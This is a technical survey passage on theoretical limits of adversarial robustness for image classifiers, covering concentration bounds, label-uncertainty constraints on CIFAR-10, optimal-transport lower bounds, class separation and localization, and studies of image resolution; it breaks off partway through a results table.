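All of these estimates are for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote that the published estimates of the concentration function were restricted to low-resolution datasets, and that none of the studies had followed the same kind of image from low to high resolution. Their own measurements on larger images concern localization. There appears to be no published estimate of the concentration function for larger photographs.

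Raising the resolution of the same pictures at a fixed ℓ∞ limit ε can't increase the risk that concentration forces on every classifier, provided each entry of a small image is the average of a block of entries in the large one. This follows without any measurement. Any set of small images corresponds to a set of large images with the same measure. Changing each entry of a large image by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so the set of large images can't expand more than the set of small ones. The conclusion also holds for ℓ2 perturbations with a fixed mean squared error per pixel.

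## 2021 to 2022: limits when errors fall on ambiguous images

The estimates of 2019 to 2021 placed a classifier's errors wherever they would spread least, without regard to labels. For CIFAR-10, the errors fell on something like the images brightest at one pixel, even if all of them are clear. A trained classifier is unlikely to err in that pattern, so the resulting limit of nearly 94% may be too high.

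Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Incorporating Label Uncertainty in Intrinsic Robustness Measures*, proposed searching only among sets that resemble the error regions of trained classifiers. They expected those classifiers to err mostly on images that people also find hard to label. In this workshop paper, they defined a measure of that difficulty and tested the idea on trained networks. They estimated the new limits in a longer 2022 paper.

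### Scoring an image's ambiguity

Suppose many people label the same image. Let p be the share who choose the label that the dataset assigns to it, and q the share who choose the most popular other label. The label uncertainty of the image is

1 − p + q.

An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the assigned label's lead over its closest rival, where the lead is the difference between the fractions of people who choose each label. It is 0 if everyone chooses the assigned label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. At 1 the two labels are tied, so a score above 1 suggests that the dataset's label is wrong. The label uncertainty of a set is the average score of its images.

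The votes come from CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 online workers to label 200 CIFAR-10 test images each, and discarded the votes of 14 who did badly on obvious images. That left 511,400 votes on 10,000 images, between 47 and 63 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, so 50 votes on each would have revealed little.

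Suppose 48 of 50 people label a picture "frog", one "horse" and one "deer". If the assigned label is "frog", it has 96% of the votes and the next most common label has 2%, so the score is 1 − 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.06. Now suppose a more ambiguous picture, in which 30 of 50 people see a cat, 15 see a dog and 5 see something else. The score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the assigned label is "cat", and 1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3 if it is "dog".

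Most CIFAR-10 images are about as clear as the frog. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The 2022 paper also mentions some 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right, because 2% of the test images is only 200.)

### Where trained networks make their errors

Zhang and Evans trained five networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and recorded their test errors at regular intervals during training. The misclassified images had higher label uncertainty than random sets of images, and their average uncertainty rose as the networks became more accurate. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern. For the leading models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, the misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

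Some evidence already linked ambiguity to robustness. Peterson and colleagues had found that networks trained on the full spread of human votes for each image resisted adversarial attacks better than networks trained on a single label.

An average of 0.17 is still fairly low. It means that 9% to 15% of the votes go against the assigned label, depending on how much the dissenters agree with one another, so most people would label a typical misclassified image correctly.

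Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the dataset. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains that the creators of CIFAR-10 found the images by searching the internet for the class names and had people remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators judged the downscaled images. A high score can therefore mean that the original label is wrong or that the image is too small to recognise. A network that gives a mislabelled image the same label as nearly all the annotators is still counted as making an error.

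### The constrained problem

The new problem adds one condition to the concentration function:

minimise μ(E_ε) over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α and label uncertainty at least γ.

Zhang and Evans prove, by the same argument as for the original problem, that the minimum is the lowest adversarial risk possible for classifiers with a clean error of at least α and errors whose average score is at least γ. Setting γ to zero recovers the original problem. Raising γ removes sets from the search, so the limit on robustness falls or stays the same.

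The condition excludes the implausible solution in the earlier example of two normally distributed classes with centres four standard deviations apart. If the label distribution at each point is the share of inputs there that come from each class, the scores of the 1% of inputs at the far end of one class average below one in a million, while those of the 1% next to a slightly misplaced boundary average about 0.8. A threshold of 0.17 therefore rules out the first set and keeps the second.

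To estimate the minimum from images, Zhang and Evans adapt the 2019 search that places balls one at a time, using cubes instead of balls for ℓ∞. At each step they discard every ball or cube whose images have an average score below γ, then choose from the rest as before. Each ball or cube must therefore meet the threshold by itself. This is stricter than the problem requires, since a very ambiguous ball could make up for a clear one.

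The convergence guarantee for the unconstrained estimate holds only in a weaker form, because the human votes approximate the true label distribution. The size of this error, d, is the absolute difference between the annotators' distribution and the true one, summed over all labels and averaged over all images. As the sample and the family of sets grow, the estimate ends up between the true minimum for a threshold of γ − d/α and the one for γ + d/α. With α = 5%, even a d of 0.01 allows the threshold to shift by 0.2, which is more than the threshold of 0.17 that Zhang and Evans used.

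That is the worst case, in which all the discrepancies fall inside the error region and are in the same direction. Random errors from only 50 votes per image would mostly average out over hundreds of images, but a bias that the annotators share would not. The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the best set on the sample, but placing balls one at a time may not find it.

### The new limits for CIFAR-10

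Only the 10,000 test images have human votes, so Zhang and Evans searched on half of them and measured the result on the other half. They repeated this five times. The table gives the average estimate of the highest robustness possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least 5%.

| Limit on perturbation | Any errors | Ambiguous errors (γ = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
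| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the condition lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points, and the constrained result typically varies by about a point between runs. The condition lowers the estimate much more for bigger perturbations.

The condition also has a larger effect at higher error rates. For a classifier with at least 8% clean error, it lowers the limit at 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best adversarially trained network at the time had roughly that error rate and was 66% accurate under attack, so the condition reduces the gap between the network's accuracy and the limit from 24 points to about 16.

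These figures divide the network's 34-point shortfall from perfect robustness into 8 points for clean error, 2 for concentration, 8 for ambiguous images and 16 unexplained. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous inputs may be a more fundamental cause of vulnerability than concentration. But at a 5% error rate, concentration accounts for more than ambiguity, about 2.6 points compared with 1.4.

The division also depends on how well the search works. As with the unconstrained estimates, the true limit may be higher than the search's estimate, although Zhang and Evans describe their figures as upper bounds on robustness. For classifiers with 8% error on ambiguous images, the true limit is between 82% and 92%, apart from sampling error. Part of the apparent drop could occur because the search does worse with fewer sets to choose from.

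For a 5% error rate at 8/255, the half-spaces of Prescott and colleagues had given an unconstrained limit of 93.7%, 1.3 points higher than the cubes gave. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of the condition. Zhang and Evans used half-spaces only for the unconstrained comparison, so a better search might also raise the constrained limit.

### Abstaining on ambiguous images

A classifier could decline to answer when a picture is ambiguous. Zhang and Evans tested this with an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Leaving out the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7 raised the network's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had failed under attack on every excluded image, leaving them out would have raised its accuracy under attack only to 60.7%.

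The percentages imply that the network classified roughly 60% of the omitted images correctly without an attack, but only about 15% under attack. Ambiguous images are therefore far more vulnerable than average, but they account for few of the failures. The network failed under attack on roughly 4,050 test images, of which about 170 were among the 200 most ambiguous and the other 96% were clearer.

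This doesn't contradict the argument about limits, because an attacker can move a clear picture into a nearby region where the classifier errs. But it means abstaining on pictures that were ambiguous to begin with can't fix most of the problem. The test also relied on human votes about the unperturbed images. A classifier in use wouldn't have those votes, and would have to judge ambiguity from an image an attacker may already have altered.

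### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 0.17 is the bottom of the range that Zhang and Evans measured for existing robust models, so their limit applies to classifiers whose errors are at least that ambiguous. A classifier trained with a new method could exceed the limit if its errors fell on clearer images, but during training the errors became more ambiguous as accuracy improved. A classifier with a lower error rate could also exceed the limit.

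Requiring high label uncertainty rules out some implausible error regions, but nobody has shown that a training method could produce the ones that remain. The 16 unexplained points may therefore reflect either poor training methods or a limit that is still too high.

Few other datasets have enough votes to repeat the estimate. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a method for combining annotators' labels, treats the roughly 50 votes per image in CIFAR-10H as far beyond normal labelling budgets. Several of the popular datasets listed in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) have 3 to 10 annotations per item. FER+, a facial expression dataset that *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses alongside CIFAR-10H, has at most 10. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) provides three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. With three votes, one dissenter raises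 an image's score from 0 to 0.67, so the scores are too coarse to rank individual images.

The scores also depend on who votes. The three annotators in that collection agreed on only 60% of the training images. The average score in CIFAR-10H implies that three of its annotators, chosen at random, would agree on at least 73% of the test images. A threshold based on one group's votes may therefore be wrong for another group's.

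Zhang and Evans tried to replace the votes with confident learning, a method that uses a trained network's predictions to flag likely label errors, but it was a poor substitute. More than 30% of the flagged images had a human score of 0, and however many images they flagged, fewer than a quarter scored above 0.5. Asking each annotator for probabilities instead of a single label could reduce the number of annotators needed. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) tried this with 248 people on the most ambiguous CIFAR-10H images.

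There appears to be no published attempt since 2022 to repeat the estimate with a better search or on another dataset.

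## 2019 to 2026: separated and localized classes

No trained classifier comes close to the robustness limits estimated for CIFAR-10, so much more robust ones may be possible. Several groups have tried to show directly that a robust classifier can exist. Their arguments depend on how far apart the classes are and how little space each one fills, rather than on how fast an error region expands.

### Pairing images from two classes

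Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most 2ε apart. An attacker who can move either one by ε can turn it into the image halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the originals. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this observation to calculate the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier of two equally common classes can have. This loss is the share of inputs misclassified under attack, by the corrupted-instance definition.

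For k cat images and k horse images, M is the largest number of pairs we can form by matching cats to horses within 2ε of them, without using any image twice. If an adversary can move each image by up to ε, every classifier gets at least M of the 2k images wrong. With 2,000 cats, 2,000 horses and 200 pairs, the error rate under attack is at least 5%.

Some classifier achieves exactly this loss. A theorem of Kőnig and Egerváry guarantees that some set of M images includes at least one end of every link. The classifier may fail on those M images. No remaining cat is within 2ε of a remaining horse, so it can label everything within ε of a remaining cat "cat" and everything else "horse".

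For general distributions, the matching becomes an optimal transport problem, in which one class is moved onto the other with as little probability as possible moving more than 2ε. If T is that smallest amount, the lowest possible loss is (1 − T)/2. This formula doesn't assume that the classifier makes errors on unperturbed inputs or that the space is concentrated.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attack, the lowest possible loss on CIFAR-10 stays at zero until ε passes 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST it rises above zero only at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), by the same group, used 5,000 images per class and found that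 the lowest possible loss under ℓ2 attack rises above zero at about 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 4.0 changes a typical entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 18 steps out of 255. Adversarial training on the cats and horses stopped converging beyond 1.5.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where randomness can help the classifier. Suppose an attacker can move any two of three images from different classes to the same point, but cannot move all three to one point. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes at each shared point is right about each image half of the time, while a deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three.

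For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible loss on the training images was zero at ℓ2 distances of 1.0 and 2.0. The best models with certified robustness had losses of 60% and 80% at those distances. The comparison slightly favors the ideal classifier, because it only has to classify the training images, while the models have to classify new ones.

### Why a sample can look more separable than it is

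Even when the minimum loss on a sample is zero, the minimum on the underlying distribution may be higher. The 2021 follow-up tested this on two overlapping normal distributions, for which the exact minimum is known. The minimum calculated from samples was too low, and the error grew with the number of dimensions.

An extreme case shows how large the error can be. Suppose both classes have the same standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. No classifier can do better than guessing, so the lowest possible loss is 50% even without an attack. But among 2,000 points from each class, the closest pair with different labels is about 9.4 apart, so the matching method gives a lowest loss of zero for every ε up to about 4.7, half that distance. In 3,072 dimensions, it gives zero for every ε up to about 37.

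Concentration is again the cause, since distances between random points in high dimensions vary little. Larger samples raise the estimated limit only very slowly, because the number of points needed to find a close pair grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Distances in standard datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes. The two middle columns give the smallest distance found.

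| Dataset | Test image to training image | Two training images | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. One SVHN picture appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can label both copies correctly.

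Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that some classifier makes no errors on such a distribution under perturbations smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. For example, an unperturbed cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the cat class is still nearest. The distances, which serve as the classifier's scores, are smooth because they can't change by more than the input moves.

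If the CIFAR-10 figure held for all possible images of the ten classes, r would be 0.106, or 27 steps out of 255, which is more than three times the usual attack limit.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not distributions, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter much. Their measurements only weakly support this. If 50,000 images of random static were each given one of ten labels at random, then by a simple calculation the closest two with different labels would differ by about 0.9 in some entry. The static would therefore be better separated than any dataset in the table, although no classifier could predict its labels.

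The ideal classifier is also impractical because it needs the distance to every possible cat image, including those nobody has photographed. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can misclassify a new picture of a cat. The picture may be at least 0.22 from every training image of another class and still be closer to one of them than to any training cat.

### A robust classifier requires a localized class

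Pal and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized. They scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and assume that no data lie within ε of its edge. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs under ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. Then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

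The overall failure rate is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class, and let the core of A be the points whose ball of radius ε lies inside A. An input of this class outside the core is either misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, so the core contains at least 1 − δ of the class.

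It remains to bound the core's volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality states that if E + F is the set of all sums of a point from E and a point from F, then

vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ vol(E)^(1/n) + vol(F)^(1/n).

Let E be the core and F a ball of radius ε centred at the origin. Every sum lies in A, so the left side is at most vol(A)^(1/n). The volume of F is εⁿ times that of the unit ball, which contains A, so the last term is at least ε·vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

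vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·vol(A) ≤ e^(−nε)·vol(A).

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the core takes up at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region. For K equally common classes, the same argument applies to each class, with Kδ in place of δ. With ten classes and a 1% failure rate, every class has at least 90% of its probability in such a core.

The condition is less demanding than it sounds, because small changes in size greatly change volume in high dimensions. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. For images the condition is even easier to meet. The cube of pixel values takes up less than e^(−0.7n) of any ball that contains it, where n is the number of dimensions, so even static spread evenly over the cube is localized relative to such a ball. The theorem alone therefore can't be used to distinguish photographs from static, and a useful test has to compare volumes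 with that of the cube.

A classifier can also be robust just because one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and the rest show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" fails on only 5% of inputs, however strong the attack. Because it assigns the entire ball to dogs, the theorem implies little about how tightly the dog pictures are packed.

### Why localization is not enough

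Two localized classes can still be impossible to tell apart. If they occupy the same small set, even an unperturbed input could belong to either class.

Localization can also fail to help when a perfect classifier exists. Suppose one class fills the left half of a ball of radius 0.5 inside the unit ball, and the other fills the right half. In 3,072 dimensions, each half has less than 10⁻⁹²⁴ of the unit ball's volume, so both classes are highly localized. The plane between the halves separates the classes perfectly, but 99% of the points are within 0.024 of it. Reflection in the plane pairs each of these points with a point of the other class at most 0.048 away. By the matching argument, every classifier fails on at least 49.5% of inputs under perturbations of up to 0.024.

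Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most η of the class's probability lies within 2ε of any other class's set. Then some classifier has a failure rate of at most δ + η under perturbations of size ε.

The classifier gives the label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set. If an input from S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, a perturbation of size ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the rest, so its label doesn't change. The classifier can fail only on class k inputs that are outside S_k, a share of at most δ, or within 2ε of another set, a share of at most η. The condition doesn't involve volume. When it holds with small δ and η, a robust classifier exists, so the earlier theorem implies localization.

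Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need an expansion of only ε rather than 2ε. The matching argument rules this out for the condition as stated. If two classes occupy tiny regions 1.5ε apart, neither lies in the other's ε-expansion, but an attacker can move inputs from both to the midpoint, so every classifier fails on half of the inputs.

They illustrate the sufficient condition with a sphere of radius 1. One class is packed around the north pole P, at angles of up to 0.1 radians from it, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. Their classifier puts its boundary at the edge of the polar class, so a perturbation of 0.05 fools it on half of that class. If the boundary is moved to an angle of 0.8, then in 3,072 dimensions a perturbation of 0.69 fools the classifier on none of the polar class and less than 0.001% of the other class. The uniform class is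 so robust because nearly all of its points lie close to the equator, at an angle of about 1.57, due to the same concentration that makes a half sphere expand so fast.

### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues went beyond an existence proof and built a usable classifier for a favourable case, in which each class lies close to its own low-dimensional flat subspace. Computer vision researchers have used this model of data for tasks such as grouping pictures of faces under changing light.

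The classifier tries to rebuild an input x from a few training images. If the columns of a matrix S are the training images, it looks for coefficients c and a remainder e that minimise

Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2)‖e‖², with x = Sc + e.

Penalising the absolute values of the coefficients makes most of them zero. The images with nonzero coefficients tend to come from the right subspace, so the classifier can take a majority vote of their labels.

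The guarantee comes from an equivalent geometric problem. Each training image s defines two parallel walls, the points d where s·d = 1 and those where s·d = −1, and together the walls enclose a many-sided solid. Solving the original problem amounts to finding the point of this solid nearest to λx, and the walls that this point touches determine which training images vote. If the nearest points for two inputs lie on the same face, the same images vote and the label is the same. The inputs that share a face form a region with flat sides that extends outward without limit. A very long perturbation can therefore provably leave the label unchanged if it stays within the region, even though a short one in another direction may change it.

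Pal and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, using 10,000 training images, and reached about 97% accuracy. For comparison, the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a distance of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network using only perturbations within the regions their own method certifies. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a distance of about 0.4, while their own classifier's predictions did not change, as the theorem guarantees.

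This test shows that the new regions include perturbations on which smoothing fails, but it only tries attacks where the new method is safe. A separate attack found perturbations that fooled the new classifier but were covered by smoothing's guarantee. The smoothing baseline was also weak because it used only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits its radius to 1.5σ. The limit is 3.8σ with the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used. Pal and colleagues also smoothed their own classifier to combine the two kinds of guarantee.

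Digits fit the subspace model better than photographs do. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first used another network to convert each image into a list of features, and their guarantees cover changes to those features. Small changes to the pixels might still change the features a lot.

### How this fits the theorems of 2018

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube of pixel values weakens as the density bound U grows, and localization forces U to be large. If a class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume e^(−an), its density must somewhere be at least (1 − δ)e^(an). Let γ = ε²/n be the mean squared error per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put the two exponentials together. With δ = 0, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is at most

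1 − e^(−n(πγ − a)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The theorem gives a strong guarantee when *a* is clearly below πγ and none when *a* is clearly above it. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 10, πγ is about 0.10. For a class uniform on a smaller cube, *a* rises from 0.094 to 0.105 as the side shrinks from 0.91 to 0.90, so the guarantee disappears between those sizes. For photographs, the rates that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured are far above πγ at the perturbation sizes that fool networks.

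The two theorems are consistent because both show that the core of a region has a small volume. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the class is spread out and conclude that little of it fits in the core, while Pal and colleagues assume that most of the class is in the core and conclude that it isn't spread out. The proof for the cube also gives the more informative version of localization needed for images. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class and is robust on 99% of that class at ε = 10, then 99% of the class fits into less than 10⁻¹³⁸ of the cube's volume.

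Separation also lets data avoid the theorem for concentrated spaces. If two equally common classes are more than ε apart, expanding one by ε doesn't reach the other, so h(1/2, ε) is at most one half and the space is not concentrated at that distance. This makes a robust classifier possible, but not every accurate classifier is robust, because each class may still be concentrated internally. For example, a perfect classifier exists for the concentric spheres, but a classifier with even a 1% error rate has an error close to a typical point.

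### Finding such a classifier

Even for a given classifier, an error may exist near a data point without an attacker being able to find it. Huang's *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) builds a general theory on this distinction. Huang models the data as lying on a smooth surface and defines each point's "escape energy" as the smallest perturbation that takes it to the classifier's boundary along an allowed path. The share of the data vulnerable at size δ is the probability that a point's escape energy is at most δ. Huang separately analyses the path of an actual attack, which uses only the information the classifier reveals along the way and may miss much of the vulnerable set.

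The theory describes vulnerability in more detail than a single robustness score, but it starts from a fixed classifier and so doesn't address whether a better one exists. It also illustrates that localization alone doesn't guarantee robustness. A surface with fewer dimensions than the input space has no volume, yet a badly placed boundary can leave any share of the data on that surface vulnerable.

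A network trained for robustness may fail to fit even its training images robustly, or it may fit them and fail on new ones. Dai and colleagues found the first problem with 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a distance where the lowest possible loss was near zero, TRADES, a standard robust training method, could not get the training loss much below 60%, when guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at short distances. Yang and colleagues found the second problem: the most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods. They attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to current training methods, since separated classes allow both.

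*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem, which suggests that better methods may not always be enough when training data is limited. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a classifier that is 100% accurate under attack. A simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier that is 100% accurate on these problems without an attack. But every learning algorithm produces classifiers whose accuracy under attack, averaged over the family, is less than 51%.

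In these problems, the sign of one particular coordinate always gives the correct label, so high accuracy is easy to achieve. An attacker can defeat that rule, and the robust rule differs between problems in ways that the training examples don't reveal. The theorem doesn't show that photographs are like this, but it does mean that separated classes and high accuracy aren't enough to conclude that a robust classifier can be learned from the available data.

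## Image resolution, from enlarged digits in 2018 to photographs in 2026

A colour photograph of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 entries that an attacker can change, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Many researchers have suspected that the number of entries alone makes large images harder to defend. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea on images of digits, which they enlarged to add pixels but no detail.

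### Digits made of larger blocks

Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, and the number of dimensions n rises from 784 to 3,136. They proved that this only rescales the limit on robustness. Suppose that for every classifier of the original digits, a random image from some class has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with probability at least p. Then the same is true of every classifier of the enlarged digits at a distance of bε, and the converse also holds.

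For the first direction, any classifier of enlarged digits can be used on the original digits by enlarging them first. By assumption, an attacker can fool this combination with probability at least p using a perturbation of length at most ε. Enlarging the perturbation repeats each change b² times, which multiplies the perturbation's length by b. The enlarged perturbation therefore has length at most bε, and it fools the classifier of enlarged digits.

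Conversely, any classifier of original digits can classify enlarged ones if each block is averaged first. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to length at most ε. If the perturbation fools the classifier with averaging, its averaged version therefore fools the original classifier.

Enlarging an image also multiplies its norm by b, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. The mean squared error per pixel, γ = ε²/n, doesn't change either. The proof doesn't depend on the images being digits.

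The theorem for the cube of pixel values can't show that enlarged digits are exactly as hard to defend as the originals. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the density bound U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Strictly, U is infinite as soon as b is 2 or more, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, because the pixels in a block always have the same value and the enlarged digits therefore fill no volume in the larger cube.

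After ordinary training, a network for enlarged digits was far easier to fool than one for the originals. With adversarial training, the curve of attack success against ε became twice as wide each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Each curve also rose suddenly once ε passed a threshold. This led Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit.

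The doubling is weak evidence for that, because any classifier that first averages the blocks shows exactly the same doubling, however fragile it is. Later estimates of concentration for MNIST also put the unavoidable risk far below that of trained networks.

Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have nearly the same number of dimensions. The photographs were easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the photographs' greater complexity.

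### Directions that training never touches

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) offers an explanation for why ordinary training would do worse on enlarged digits. Each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by a combination of training images. All the pixels in a block of an enlarged digit have the same value, so every step changes the weights within a block equally, and the differences between those weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these differences by raising some pixels of a block and lowering others. Changes that leave every block's average the same account for three quarters of the dimensions of the image space with 2 × 2 blocks (b = 2), and 15 out of 16 with 4 × 4 blocks (b = 4).

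Melamed and colleagues prove that such directions make a two-layer network vulnerable when only its first layer is trained. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust. The proof doesn't cover the networks in the 2018 experiment, which were convolutional, but the same leftover randomness could also make them vulnerable.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) enlarged MNIST images more simply, by putting a plain grey border around the digits, and trained a convolutional network on the result. The wider the border, the smaller the perturbation that fooled the network. The border can't have changed the best possible robustness, because a classifier could crop it off.

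Haldar and colleagues then turned to photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Ordinary networks reached about 99% accuracy at every size, but ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often on larger images. The number of entries per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the number of independent ways in which the images vary locally rose only from 21 to 23. They conclude that the gap between these two numbers makes networks vulnerable. Their comparison included no adversarially trained networks, although adversarial training had removed the disadvantage of larger images on enlarged digits.

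### Photographs at four sizes

The largest study of resolution so far appeared in June 2026. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them, so that the higher resolutions contain real detail. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

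They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways: on ordinary images, with adversarial training, and with two defences that clean up the input, one by JPEG compression and one by removing noise. This produced 192 networks, each used with only one size of image.

Before attacking the networks, they measured how localized the classes are. For each class they drew a box around all its images, with sides parallel to the class's principal components instead of the pixel axes. They then calculated

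λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The box has volume e^(−λn), so the geometric mean of its side lengths is e^(−λ). The table gives the average λ over the classes of each collection. These measurements used smaller images than the attacks did.

| Pixels a side | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

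For VegSeed, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05, when the full range of a pixel value is 1.

The theorem for the cube gives a useful guarantee only if πγ is greater than λ. The lowest λ among the listed classes is 0.66, for pizza at 32 pixels. For that class, an attacker would have to change a typical entry by about 117 steps out of 255 before the theorem guaranteed anything. The attacks on actual networks mostly needed a γ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, which is a typical change of at most 2.6 steps. At those sizes λ is more than 2,000 times πγ, so the bound is vacuous.

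The values of λ are uncertain. A box has zero volume unless the class has more images than dimensions, and at 96 pixels there are 27,648 dimensions. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed them until each class had at least 30,000 images, about 100 from each photograph. With barely more images than dimensions, the box still comes out too thin. By a standard formula for random matrices, λ for 30,000 samples of pure static would rise by nearly 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels, even though static is equally spread out at every size. Variants of the same photograph are far from independent, so the error for real images is probably larger. This error could account for a good part of the rise in λ with resolution, but not for a factor of 2,000.

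A large λ also doesn't mean that a class is easy to defend. Enlarged digits have an infinite λ but are no safer than the originals. Most of the localization is common to all classes, since λ for VegSeed as a whole rises from 0.43 at 32 pixels to 2.31 at 96. The separation between classes matters too, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it intractable to measure for real images.

### Smaller changes per pixel, but longer perturbations

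The theorem didn't help, so they attacked all 192 networks. The attack takes up to 5,000 small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. For each network, they found the γ at which the attack fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this γ, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size, and the ℓ2 length √(nγ) it implies.

| | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
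|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed: γ | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed: length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30: γ | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
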